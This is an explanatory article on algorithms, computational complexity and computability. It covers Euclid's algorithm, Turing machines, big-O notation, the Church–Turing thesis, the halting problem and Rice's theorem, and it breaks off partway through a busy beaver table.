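# Algorithms, computational complexity and the limits of what computers can compute

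## What are a problem, an algorithm and a running time?

An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions that turns any instance of a problem into an answer. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the method a navigation app uses to pick a route. Computability theory, a branch of mathematics that began in the 1930s, is the study of which problems algorithms can solve at all. Computational complexity theory, which grew out of it in the 1960s, is the study of the resources needed to solve them, mainly time and memory. Researchers in both fields have proved that certain tasks are impossible, or impossible without a certain amount of these resources, and they also rely on some famous unproven conjectures. Their results come up often in arguments about superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers treat the limits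 of computation as limits on any such system, while others think the limits are too far off to constrain it much.

### Problems, instances and input size

In computer science, a problem is a general question with infinitely many possible inputs, and an instance is one of those inputs. For example, finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, the largest whole number that divides both exactly, is a problem, and the pair 252 and 105 is an instance. The distinction matters because any single instance has a trivial solution. A program that only prints "21" gives the correct answer for 252 and 105 without doing any arithmetic. The difficulty appears only when one method must handle every instance. This is why theorists who want to know how hard chess is let the board grow to n by n squares, because ordinary chess has only finitely many positions.

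Much of the theory concerns yes-or-no problems, which specialists call decision problems. Two standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* are whether a given number is prime and whether a round trip can visit every city on a list without exceeding a given total distance, when the distances between the cities are known. Formally, a yes-or-no problem is the set of inputs for which the answer is yes, and solving it means deciding whether a given input belongs to that set.

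Considering only yes-or-no problems is less limiting than it may seem. Suppose the task is to find a factor of 91. The yes-or-no version is "does x have a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than y?", and anyone who can answer that can find a factor by repeatedly halving the range of possible divisors. With x = 91, the answer is yes when y is 45, 22 or 11, but no when y is 5, so the smallest divisor greater than 1 is between 6 and 11. Three more questions show that it is 7. The number of questions grows only with the number of digits in x, so a fast method for the yes-or-no version would give a fast method for finding factors.

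Theorists measure the size of an input by the number of symbols needed to write it down, so 252 has size 3 in decimal and size 8 in binary (11111100). A number's value can be far larger than its size. Sixty binary digits, which fit on a line of print, can express a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A method whose work grows in proportion to the value of its input is therefore impractical even on inputs short enough to copy by hand in a minute.

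### Euclid's algorithm

The word "algorithm" descends from the name of al-Khwārizmī, a Persian author of textbooks who worked around the year 825. By 1950, according to the computer scientist Donald Knuth in *The Art of Computer Programming*, which InformIT excerpts, people most often used it for one procedure in particular, the method for finding greatest common divisors in Euclid's *Elements* of about 300 BC. In modern form it has three steps:

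1. Divide the larger number by the smaller and note the remainder.
2. If the remainder is zero, stop. The smaller number is the answer.
3. Otherwise put the smaller number in place of the larger, put the remainder in place of the smaller, and go back to step 1.

On 252 and 105 it runs as follows:

- 252 = 2 × 105 + 42
- 105 = 2 × 42 + 21
- 42 = 2 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21. To see why the method works, we can write each division as m = qn + r. Any number that divides both m and n also divides r, because r = m − qn, and any number that divides both n and r also divides m. So 252 and 105 have the same common divisors as 105 and 42, which have the same ones as 42 and 21. The largest of those is 21.

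Knuth gives five features that an algorithm must have, and Euclid's method has them all. It takes input from a specified set (two positive whole numbers) and produces output that has a specified relation to the input. It is finite, meaning that it stops after finitely many steps whatever the input, because each remainder is smaller than the divisor and a shrinking sequence of whole numbers must reach zero. It is also definite, meaning that each step has exactly one meaning. The recipe instruction "add a dash of salt" is not definite, because it leaves open where the salt goes. Euclid's first step would not be definite either if it ever required division by zero, but step 2 stops the process before that can happen.

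The fifth feature is effectiveness, which means that a person with pencil and paper could carry out each step exactly and in a finite time. Dividing whole numbers is effective, but dividing two arbitrary infinite decimals is not, because nobody could finish writing the inputs down. An instruction can be definite without being effective. Knuth's example is a step that begins "if 4 is the largest integer n for which" the equation wⁿ + xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The condition is clear, but nobody can carry out the step without a procedure for determining whether 4 is the largest such n.

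All this is informal. Moshe Vardi, in *What Is an Algorithm?*, warns that an intuitive notion of an algorithm is not a formal one, and the experts he cites disagree about the right definition. But a precise model of a machine is enough to prove results about what machines can and cannot do.

### Turing machines

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1936) supplied the standard formal definition of an algorithm in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"). He compared a person working out a number to a machine with a finite number of internal conditions, now usually called states. The machine works on a tape divided into squares, each of them blank or bearing one symbol, and its reading head scans one square at a time. The next action depends only on the current state and the symbol under the head. The machine can write or erase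 a symbol on that square, move one square left or right, and change state. Its program is a finite table of rules for these actions. The tape has no end, so the machine never runs out of room.

A machine of this kind with two states can add 1 to a binary number. The rules below are simplified from a program in the University of Cambridge's *Turing Machine Example Programs*. The head starts on the leftmost digit.

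| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the end | 0 | 0 | right | Find the end |
| Find the end | 1 | 1 | right | Find the end |
| Find the end | blank | blank | left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | none | Stop |
| Carry | 1 | 0 | left | Carry |
| Carry | blank | 1 | none | Stop |

If the tape reads 1011, which is eleven in binary, the head moves right past the four digits, reaches a blank and steps back onto the last 1. In the "carry" state, the machine changes that 1 to 0 and moves left, does the same with the next 1, then reaches a 0, changes it to 1 and stops. The tape now reads 1100, which is twelve. A schoolchild carries in the same way when adding 1 to 1,099.

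So far each task needs its own machine. Turing next showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. He numbered the states and symbols, wrote every rule as a short string of letters, joined the strings together and replaced each letter with a digit. This turns a rule table into a single whole number. The number for a small machine that prints 010101… forever has 47 digits. The first ten, 3133253117, encode its first rule: in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2.

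The universal machine starts with such a description written on its own tape. It keeps a running record of the other machine's tape, head position and state. At each step it searches the description for the rule that fits the current state and symbol, then updates the record, so it produces the same output as the machine it imitates. An ordinary computer does much the same when it loads a program from memory. Because a program is a string of symbols, it can also serve as the input to another program, which matters a great deal for computability. "Does this program ever stop?" is then a problem in the technical sense, with infinitely many instances.

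### Counting the steps

The machine that adds 1 takes eight steps on 1011: five to find the end and step back, three to carry. On 1010, which is just as long, it takes six, and on 1111 it takes ten. To get a single figure for each input size, theorists usually take the maximum. The worst-case running time of an algorithm is the largest number of steps it takes on any input of size n, or in symbols

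t(n) = max { steps on x : x has size n }.

Here a number with n binary digits needs n + 1 steps in the first state and at most n + 1 in the second, so t(n) = 2n + 2.

The worst case sets an upper limit on an algorithm's running time, but the average can be much lower. The French mathematician Gabriel Lamé proved in 1844 that Euclid's algorithm never needs more divisions than five times the number of decimal digits in the smaller number. The pairs that need the most divisions for their size are neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each term the sum of the two before it). With 89 and 55, for instance, the smaller number goes into the larger only once at every division but the last, so the numbers shrink as slowly as possible. The algorithm takes nine divisions, compared with three for 252 and 105. If one number n is fixed and the other ranges over all whole numbers,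 the average number of divisions is about 0.84 times the natural logarithm of n, according to Knuth in the InformIT excerpt. For a hundred-digit n, that is fewer than 200 divisions, compared with Lamé's limit of 500.

The rate of growth matters more than the exact formula 2n + 2. Another programmer might add a third state to bring the head back to the last digit, which would change the count but not its rate of growth. The notation for rates of growth owes its modern use in computer science to a letter by Knuth (1976), *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta*. A running time is O(f(n)), "order at most f(n)", if it is at most some constant multiple of f(n) for all sufficiently large n. Thus 2n + 2 is O(n), because it is at most 3n once n reaches 2. Ω(f(n)) means "order at least f(n)", with the inequality reversed, and Θ(f(n)) means that both hold. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a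 running time of 10n³ − 20n² + 1 is Θ(n³), which is enough to predict that doubling a long input will multiply the time by about eight.

Knuth wrote his letter because colleagues kept using O for the wrong purpose. They would reject a sorting method "because its running time is O(n²)". But O gives only an upper bound, and an algorithm that takes n steps is also O(n²), so that bound alone is no reason to reject a method. The notation also leaves out constant factors. A running time of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n counts as O(n), though no computer could finish even the smallest case.

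With constants of a sensible size, growth is what decides whether a computation is practical. These are the times for a machine that performs a billion steps a second:

| Steps needed | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 nanoseconds | 50 nanoseconds | 100 nanoseconds |
| n² | 100 nanoseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| n³ | 1 microsecond | 125 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
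| 2ⁿ | 1 microsecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

At n = 10, the last two rows, n³ and 2ⁿ, are almost equal at 1,000 and 1,024 steps. After that 2ⁿ grows much faster, because it doubles each time n increases by 1, while n³ grows only eightfold when n doubles. A running time of 2ⁿ is exponential. A running time bounded by a fixed power of n is polynomial, which theorists use as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

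Trial division, which factors a number by testing one possible divisor after another, belongs in the exponential row. It only has to test divisors up to the number's square root, but for a hundred-digit number that can still mean about 10⁵⁰ divisions. Euclid's algorithm needs at most 500 divisions for two numbers of that length.

### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound for a problem is a step count that some algorithm achieves. A lower bound is a step count that no algorithm in a stated model can beat. Suppose the task is to find the largest of n different numbers, and the only permitted operation is to compare two of them. Going down the list and remembering the largest so far takes n − 1 comparisons, which is an upper bound. For the lower bound, every number except the largest must lose at least one comparison, since otherwise it could still be the largest. Each comparison has only one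 loser, so every algorithm needs at least n − 1 comparisons. The two bounds are equal, so the minimum for this problem in this model is exactly n − 1 comparisons.

Lower bounds are usually harder to prove than upper bounds. To prove an upper bound, a researcher needs one algorithm and a count of its steps, but a lower bound must hold for every algorithm that solves the problem, including those nobody has thought of yet.

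A proof that no fast algorithm exists for a problem has to rule out every possible method, including those no one has thought of. Euclid's algorithm illustrates why. Many people learn at school to find a greatest common divisor by factoring: 252 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 7 and 105 is 3 × 5 × 7, so their greatest common divisor is 3 × 7 = 21. No one knows a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer, but Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor quickly without factoring. Someone who assumed that every method must use the factors would wrongly conclude that greatest common divisors are also hard to compute.

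Decades of failure to find a fast method are some evidence that none exists, but they do not amount to a lower bound, because someone may still find one. For the round trip through n cities, the obvious method is to try every order, of which there can be as many as n! (that is, n × (n − 1) × … × 1). In 1962 Richard Bellman reduced the number of steps to about 2ⁿ × n² by solving smaller subproblems and storing their best values for reuse. At a billion steps a second, 20 cities would take 77 years by the obvious method and under half a second by Bellman's, although his is still exponential. Mathematicians had studied how to tell whether a number is prime long before digital computers, yet the first proven polynomial-time algorithm for it, by Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, did not appear in print until 2004.

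### Whether and at what cost

Knuth points out that there is an algorithm for deciding whether White can always win at chess if nobody makes a mistake. The algorithm is finite, but it would take so long that he thought it a safe bet nobody alive would learn the answer that way. The problem is computable, but not practically by that method. In the 1930s, Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church showed that some other problems have no algorithm at all. Whether a problem can be solved is a separate question from how long solving it takes. Faster computers can make more computations practical, but they can't solve a problem that has no algorithm.

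The computer scientist Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that the difficulty of a computation depends on the problem itself, not just on the machine. According to *Computational Complexity* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he held that relative difficulty is as intrinsic to a computable function as uncomputability is to the functions that no machine can compute.

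## Is there an exact definition of an algorithm, and does it cover all computation?

Turing argued in 1936 that a Turing machine, which reads one square at a time and follows a short table of rules, can compute everything a person could compute by following instructions. Most computer scientists now take this claim for granted. They agree much less about what an algorithm is, and logicians have proposed several conflicting definitions. A few researchers claim that some systems, such as the Internet or a computer used near a black hole, could compute more than any Turing machine.

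### Turing's clerk

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations on paper. Turing's approach was to ignore what this clerk might be thinking about and to look only at what the clerk does. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, list the limits that he thought any clerk must have:

- The clerk writes symbols on paper, and the paper may as well be a strip of squares.
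- There are only finitely many different symbols. With infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
- The clerk has only finitely many "states of mind", for the same reason.
- The clerk can see at most some fixed number B of squares at once.
- The next action depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind.
- In one simple operation the clerk changes at most one symbol, on a square in view, and can only look next at squares within a fixed distance.

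These limits describe something close to a Turing machine. The clerk has finitely many states of mind and can see finitely many combinations of symbols, so a finite table can list what the clerk does in every case. The main difference is that the clerk can see B squares at once, while the machine reads only one. But the machine can visit the B squares in turn and use its state to record what was on them. With ten symbols and three squares in view, for example, there are only 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, so a finite number of extra states is enough. The machine takes more steps than the clerk but gets the same result.

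Turing argued that a written note can replace the clerk's "state of mind", which may sound too vague for mathematics. The clerk could stop work at any point, leave a note explaining how to continue, and come back later. *Foundational Analyses of Computation* (Gurevich, 2012) quotes this argument at length.

The logician Kurt Gödel accepted this analysis at first but later raised a doubt. He wrote that people understand abstract ideas better as they use them, so the mind keeps developing and the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. The logician Stephen Kleene replied that an algorithm is something one mathematician can describe completely to another before anyone uses it. Such a description cannot depend on ideas the clerk has not had yet. I think Kleene's reply works for algorithms, but it leaves open what mathematicians can achieve without following one.

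### The Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines can compute exactly the functions on the whole numbers that a person could compute by following fixed rules, with unlimited paper and time. A function here is any assignment of outputs to inputs, so a yes-or-no problem is a function with two possible outputs.

Alonzo Church proposed his own definition in 1936, shortly before Turing, using the lambda calculus, a notation in which computing means substituting expressions into one another. Gödel had another definition, the recursive functions, which uses systems of equations to give a function's value in terms of other values. Church and Kleene proved that these two definitions define the same functions, and Turing proved that his machines compute those functions too. Later general-purpose models, including modern programming languages, also compute the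 same functions.

This agreement is good evidence for the thesis, because the definitions start from such different ideas. But it is not conclusive, and logicians had been wrong about a similar question before. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem introduced the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before the loop starts. For some time they seemed to include everything that was intuitively computable. Then in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann found a function that anyone can compute by hand but that is not primitive recursive. A common modern version has three rules:

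- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1) when m is above 0
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)) when both are above 0

For example, A(1, 0) = A(0, 1) = 2, so A(1, 1) = A(0, 2) = 3. The values soon become enormous, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. A Turing machine can compute this function, given enough time and tape. In ninety years nobody has found a similar counterexample to Turing's definition.

Gödel was convinced by Turing's argument that his definition left nothing out, rather than by the agreement between definitions. Church wrote in a 1935 letter that Gödel found the proposal based on the lambda calculus "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel later accepted Turing's definition, even though it picks out the same functions as the lambda calculus.

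The claim is a thesis rather than a theorem because it connects an exact idea with an informal one. One half is easy to show, because a person can follow any Turing machine's table by hand and so compute whatever the machine computes. The harder half is that no rule-following method can do more than a Turing machine. Church and Kleene thought this could not be proved, because "following fixed rules" has no exact meaning. Others, including the logician Elliott Mendelson, thought that Turing's argument was already a proof, and that mathematicians often successfully match an informal idea with a formal one.

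The philosopher Saul Kripke tried to prove the harder half of the Church–Turing thesis from logic. He argued that a computation is a kind of deduction, in which each step follows from the instructions and the results so far. If first-order logic, the standard formal language for mathematics, can express every such step, then a Turing machine can reach the same result by searching through all possible proofs. The computer scientist Michael Rabin objected that this is circular, because someone who doubts the Church–Turing thesis can also suspect that some stronger machine could check proofs in a stronger logic. Kripke's argument therefore relies on another thesis, that first-order logic can express every step of a computation, though this thesis is perhaps more familiar.

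### Functions and algorithms

Turing's definition settles which functions are computable, but two different algorithms can compute the same function. Euclid's original method repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, while the modern version divides. For 1,000,000 and 1, the original needs 999,999 subtractions and the modern version needs one division. A Turing machine has no built-in division, and as Gurevich notes, its program would probably do each division by repeated subtraction. The difference between the two methods would then disappear. For reasons like this, Vardi thinks that people who say an algorithm simply is a Turing machine misread Turing's paper.

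Checking whether a word is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same backwards, is another example of how a model can compute every computable function and still leave out some algorithms. A Turing machine with two tapes can copy the word onto the second tape, then read one copy forwards and the other backwards, in time proportional to the word's length n. With only one tape, the time must grow at least as fast as n²/log n, even if the tape is a grid instead of a strip, according to Gurevich's *What Is an Algorithm?* (2011).

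### Gurevich's three postulates

Yuri Gurevich, a logician at Microsoft Research, wanted a definition that would preserve an algorithm's own steps. He limited it to sequential algorithms, which do a bounded amount of work at each step and were almost the only ones in use before the 1950s. On his definition, a sequential algorithm is anything that satisfies three postulates:

1. Sequential time. The algorithm has a collection of states, some of which are initial states, and a rule τ that takes each state to the next.
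2. Abstract state. Each state is a set of objects with named relations and operations on them, and every state uses the same finite list of names. A step does not change the set of objects. If two states differ only in which objects play which roles, the next states differ only in the same way.
3. Bounded exploration. There is a finite set T of expressions such that whenever two states X and Y agree on the value of every expression in T, the algorithm makes the same changes to both. In symbols, Δ(X) = Δ(Y), where Δ(X) is the set of changes that turn X into τ(X).

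For Euclid's algorithm, the objects include the natural numbers, one of the operations is "remainder", and a, b and d are named values that can change. A single step is:

if b = 0 then d := a; otherwise a := b and b := a mod b, both at once.

To decide what to change, Euclid's algorithm needs the values of only a few expressions, such as b = 0 and a mod b, however large the numbers are. But an instruction to check, in a single step, whether every point in a network has a connection breaks the bounded exploration postulate. The network may have any number of points, so no finite set T of expressions is enough. Both examples come from Gurevich's *The Sequential ASM Thesis* (1999).

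The "ASM" in that title stands for abstract state machine, which is a program made of conditional assignments like the one above. Gurevich proved in 2000 that every algorithm that satisfies the three postulates has an abstract state machine with the same states and the same rule τ. This machine matches the algorithm step for step, which a Turing machine usually cannot do. The claim that every sequential algorithm satisfies the postulates is again a thesis. Gurevich doesn't claim to have defined algorithms in general. He compares the idea of an algorithm to the idea of a number, which once covered only the positive whole numbers and now includes fractions, complex numbers and much else. Parallel, interactive and quantum algorithms have similarly extended the idea of an algorithm, and he thinks it may never become fixed.

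### Recursors, and a case where the definitions disagree

The mathematician Yiannis Moschovakis has a different starting point. He thinks that machines only model implementations of algorithms, and that the algorithm itself is a recursive definition, which he calls a recursor. For powers of a positive number x, the equations are:

- x⁰ = 1
- xʸ⁺¹ = x × xʸ

To give these equations a meaning, we can start with a function that is undefined for every input. Applying the equations once gives x⁰ = 1 for every x, applying them again gives x¹ = x, and so on. The function this process builds is the "least fixed point" of the equations.

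Two programs can compute 3³ in different ways. One works downwards, treating 3³ as 3 × 3², 3² as 3 × 3¹, and 3¹ as 3 × 3⁰. When it reaches 3⁰ = 1, it goes back and does the three multiplications it postponed. The other works upwards from 1, multiplying by 3 three times. Both compute 3 × 1, 3 × 3 and 3 × 9, in that order. If the equations are the algorithm, these programs can count as two implementations of the same algorithm. Under Gurevich's postulates, they are different algorithms because their states are different. The downward program has to store a growing list of postponed multiplications, while the upward program needs only a counter and the product so far.

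The disagreement is slightly less sharp than this makes it look, since someone could also write separate recursive equations for the upward program. Vardi points out that recursors and abstract state machines can model each other, so we cannot decide on mathematical grounds alone which definition comes first. He suggests accepting both, as physicists accept that light is both a wave and a particle.

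Gurevich also uses the example of computing powers to criticise recursors. A person who wants 3² needs to know what to do and when to stop, but the fixed-point process produces the squares of all numbers at the same stage. Some recursors need infinitely many stages to produce a value, so no machine could run them. If an algorithm must be something a person could carry out with pencil and paper, as Knuth requires, I think Gurevich is right that some recursors are not algorithms.

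### Gandy and Sieg on machines

Robin Gandy, Turing's student, noticed that Turing's argument does not obviously apply to machines, because a clerk does one thing at a time but a machine can have many parts working at once. In 1980 Gandy replaced the clerk's limits with two physical ones: a machine's parts cannot be smaller than some minimum size, and no signal travels faster than light. From these he developed four principles. The most important is local causation, which means the next state of each region depends only on a neighbourhood of bounded size. He proved that any device that obeys the four principles computes only what a Turing machine can, however many of its parts work at once.

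Wilfried Sieg later simplified Gandy's principles and wrote similar axioms for the human clerk, hoping to "dispense with" the Church–Turing thesis. Gurevich objects that many real methods break these axioms. Some machines have parts that do not work in step, and in some theoretical circuits a single gate reads any number of inputs at once, which violates local causation. A Turing machine can still simulate such a circuit, so the objection is a problem for the axioms but not for the thesis. Gandy and Sieg wanted to find out what machines can compute, and their work is less useful for deciding when two programs are the same algorithm.

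### Dershowitz and Gurevich's proof

Gurevich's three postulates do not imply the Church–Turing thesis, because they do not limit what an algorithm's initial state can contain. It could include a complete table of which programs eventually stop, which no Turing machine can compute. Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*, add a fourth postulate, which allows only clearly computable basic operations in the initial state. They prove from the four postulates that every numerical function an algorithm can compute is recursive, and therefore Turing-computable. They prove the same for functions on strings of symbols, using a different set of basic operations.

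Boker and Dershowitz discuss two objections. The first is that the proof only shifts the question to whether the four postulates cover everything that is effective. The second is that the argument is partly circular, since it uses the recursive functions to specify which initial data are acceptable. They answer the second with their own 2005 version, which instead requires the initial state to contain only finite data beyond a basic description of the objects. They have shown that both versions allow the same functions. Dershowitz is defending his own work here, but the answer seems sound. It does not address the first objection. The proof does make disagreement more specific, since anyone who rejects the thesis for sequential algorithms has to say which postulate is wrong.

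### The physical thesis and the efficiency thesis

The thesis discussed so far concerns what a person can compute with pencil and paper. Boker and Dershowitz distinguish it from the physical thesis, which claims that a person who may use any physical device still cannot compute more than a Turing machine. The physical thesis depends on the laws of physics as well as on logic, and they report that it has far less support. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a related principle that a universal computing machine, which in his version was a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system.

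The extended Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine needs at most polynomially more steps than any other effective method. Large quantum computers would refute it if they are as fast on certain problems as most experts expect. They would not refute the original thesis, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though perhaps very slowly.

### Claims to compute more than a Turing machine

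Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin argued that interactive programs go beyond Turing machines, because a program that keeps exchanging messages with its surroundings does not compute one function from one input. The usual reply is that each round of the exchange still computes a function, which takes the new message and a record of what happened before and gives the program's response. We can then ask whether a Turing machine could compute that function.

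Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001), in *Beyond the Turing Limit*, agree that interaction alone is not enough. They add evolution, by which people keep changing the system's hardware and software in ways that no program determines, as happens with the Internet. Their model is a Turing machine that receives "advice", a string of symbols that need not be computable and that depends only on how much input has arrived, not on its content.

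They show how powerful this is with an example. Suppose the machine receives the description of another machine, M, and has to decide whether M ever stops when its input is its own description. If the description has length n, the advice is a machine B of the same length, chosen because it runs the longest of all the machines of that length that eventually stop. The system runs M and B side by side. If M stops by the time B does, the answer is yes. If M is still running when B stops, M will never stop, because no machine of its length that stops runs longer than B. This method gives the right answer for every M, which no ordinary Turing machine can do.

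All of the extra power comes from the advice. An algorithm that found B for every n would solve the same problem by itself, so no such algorithm exists. Nobody has shown that the unplanned changes engineers make to the Internet contain useful advice of this kind, and unplanned changes are not necessarily uncomputable. The claim also requires the system to run forever, because over any finite period it receives only finitely many symbols of advice, which an ordinary program could contain from the start.

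Wiedermann later applied these models to minds. He argued that humans and artificial systems could both, in principle, exceed Turing machines because they interact and evolve. He also argued that human-level intelligence is limited to problems of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, a certain checkable condition holds?", and that no known principle would let artificial systems go further. He concluded that we should not expect superintelligence, by which he meant a system that solves problems humans could not solve even in principle. But he accepted that future machines could solve problems within human reach much faster and more reliably, so his argument does not rule out superintelligence in the more common sense of far exceeding human performance. He also admitted that nobody knows how to obtain the uncomputable advice, which leaves little reason to think that real minds have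 any.

Other proposals depend on infinite precision. If a device could store exactly a number whose nth binary digit is 1 when the nth program eventually stops and 0 when it doesn't, it could tell which programs stop by reading the digits. Hava Siegelmann has described neural networks that can compute more than Turing machines because their weights can be exact real numbers. The logician Martin Davis objected that the uncomputability was in those numbers from the beginning. Reading the digits would also be impractical, since the thousandth binary digit would require measuring the number to about one part in 10³⁰¹. Kripke pointed out that a physical constant, such as the proton-to-electron mass ratio, might have uncomputable digits, and that no known law excludes this. If one did, and if measurement could continue without limit, the physical thesis would be false, though we would have no reason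 to expect the digits to be useful for answering any question of interest.

An accelerating machine would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. Its first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so the total time, 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds two seconds. After two seconds, a user could check whether the program had ever stopped. Some researchers think general relativity allows something similar near certain black holes, where an observer could receive the results of an endless computation within a finite time. Critics reply that the proposal's assumptions do not fit current physics. Even if they did, signals could travel only from Earth towards the black hole, so the observer might learn the answer but could not send it back to Earth.

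A device that produces truly random digits will almost certainly print a sequence that no Turing machine can print, but it is not computing a function, because its output can change from one run to the next. If a method uses random choices and gives the right answer with high probability, a Turing machine can find that answer by trying all the possible choices and taking the most common result.

### Trained neural networks

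A trained neural network running on a digital computer is an algorithm in Turing's sense. Its weights are a finite list of numbers, each stored in a fixed number of bits, unlike the exact real numbers in Siegelmann's networks. To produce an output, the computer multiplies, adds and applies a few other fixed operations to these numbers, all of which a clerk with enough paper could do. The network is an algorithm whether a programmer or a training process set its weights.

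It also makes no difference if the network continues to learn. Gurevich argues that when a program rewrites itself, the part that changes is really data, while the program that changes it stays fixed. A network's weights are data in the same way. A network of fixed size with no outside memory is weaker than a Turing machine. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen state that discrete neural networks can transform streams of input in exactly the same ways as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no tape.

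A neural network that labels photographs computes a definite function from pixels to labels, but some of the labels may be wrong. So it is an algorithm for the function it computes, but only a heuristic for the problem its users want to solve. If no algorithm solves a problem, every such network must give a wrong answer or no answer on some instances of it, although these may not be the instances people care about.

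## Which problems can no computer solve?

A simple counting argument proves that most yes-or-no problems have no algorithm, but it doesn't produce an example that anyone would want to solve. The standard example of an unsolvable problem that people would want to solve is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Logicians have used it to find limits on checking programs, computing certain numbers and proving theorems.

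### More problems than programs

Every program is a finite string of symbols, so we can list all programs as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. A yes-or-no problem about whole numbers is an infinite row of answers, one for each number. The row for "is n even?", starting at n = 1, begins no, yes, no, yes.

We can now describe a row that no program produces. Its entry for 1 is the opposite of P₁'s answer on input 1, its entry for 2 is the opposite of P₂'s answer on input 2, and so on. If a program gives no answer on its own number, the entry is yes. The row differs from every program's answers at that program's own number, so no program solves the problem the row represents.

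Georg Cantor used the same method in 1891 to show that nobody can list all infinite sequences of two symbols. Mathematicians call a collection countable if its members fit into a list, and uncountable otherwise. There are countably many programs but uncountably many yes-or-no problems, so most of these problems have no algorithm. Nearly all of the problems without algorithms are of no interest to anyone, and most can't even be described in words, because descriptions are finite strings, as programs are.

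### The halting problem

An instance of the halting problem consists of a program P and an input x, and the problem is to decide whether P eventually stops when it runs on x. Many instances are easy. A program that counts down from x to zero stops, and one that only repeats "go back to line 1" does not. Running P can show that it stops but not that it never will, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later.

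The proof that no algorithm solves the halting problem goes back to Turing's 1936 paper, although this version is a later simplification:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any P and x, always finishes, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write another program, D. Its input is the text of a program P. D first runs H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
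3. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Either way H is wrong, which contradicts step 1.

Anyone who had H could easily write D, so H cannot exist. Programmers routinely give a program its own text as input, for example when they use a compiler to translate its own source code. The proof makes no assumptions about how H works. It doesn't rule out a program that sometimes outputs "don't know" but is otherwise always right.

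The problem does not become easier if the program has no input. Given P and x, we can write a new program that writes x on a blank tape and then runs P. An algorithm for programs that start on a blank tape would therefore solve the general problem too. This is a reduction, which translates one problem into another so that an algorithm for the second also solves the first.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice published a much more general result about the functions that programs compute. A program's function gives the program's output on each input where it stops, and is undefined on the others. Let S be any set of such functions, and suppose at least one program computes a function in S and at least one computes a function outside it. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program P, whether the function P computes is in S.

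No algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts every list of numbers correctly. Suppose there were such an algorithm, A. To find out whether a program M stops on input x, we could write a program Q that first runs M on x, ignores the result, and then sorts its own input by a method known to work. If M stops on x, Q sorts every list. If M never stops, Q never outputs anything. We could therefore use A to decide whether any program stops on any input. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

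Another example is whether a program prints 21 on at least one input. The proof is the same, except that Q prints 21 after running M. For the general theorem, if the function with no output on any input is outside S, Q runs M and then computes some function in S. If that function is in S, Q instead computes a function outside S after running M, and we reverse the answers.

The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text or about what the program does within a fixed number of steps. An algorithm can decide whether a program has more than 100 lines, or whether it stops on input 7 within 1,000 steps.

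Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about all programs, but people can often prove what a particular program does. For example, Euclid's algorithm always stops because its remainders keep shrinking. Programmers can also use restricted languages in which every program stops, such as those whose only loops repeat a number of times known in advance. *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку* ("8 quadrillion years to check"), an RBC-Ukraine news article of October 2026, wrongly treats Rice's theorem as proof that nobody can guarantee an AI system's safe behaviour. Developers need to check only the system they have built.

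### Computers with finite memory

The halting problem is decidable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite, unlike a Turing machine's endless tape. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ possible configurations. If it receives no outside input, each configuration determines the next. So if it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever.

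This is seldom useful, because 2ᵐ is enormous. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and one kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶. For real computers, then, the difficulty is the amount of computation required.

We may need to know whether a program would stop with unlimited memory, even though real computers have a limited amount. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on and stop at the first counterexample. A real computer running it would eventually run out of memory, but that would not settle the conjecture. We want to know whether the program would stop if it had all the memory it needed.

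### The busy beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó wanted a simple example of a function that no program can compute, and in 1962 he invented the busy beaver game. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, can take before stopping if its tape starts with only 0s. Machines that never stop do not count. Only finitely many machines have n states, so there is always a maximum. For two states there are 6,561 possible rule tables, counting a missing rule as an instruction to stop. This one runs the longest:

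| State | Symbol read | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
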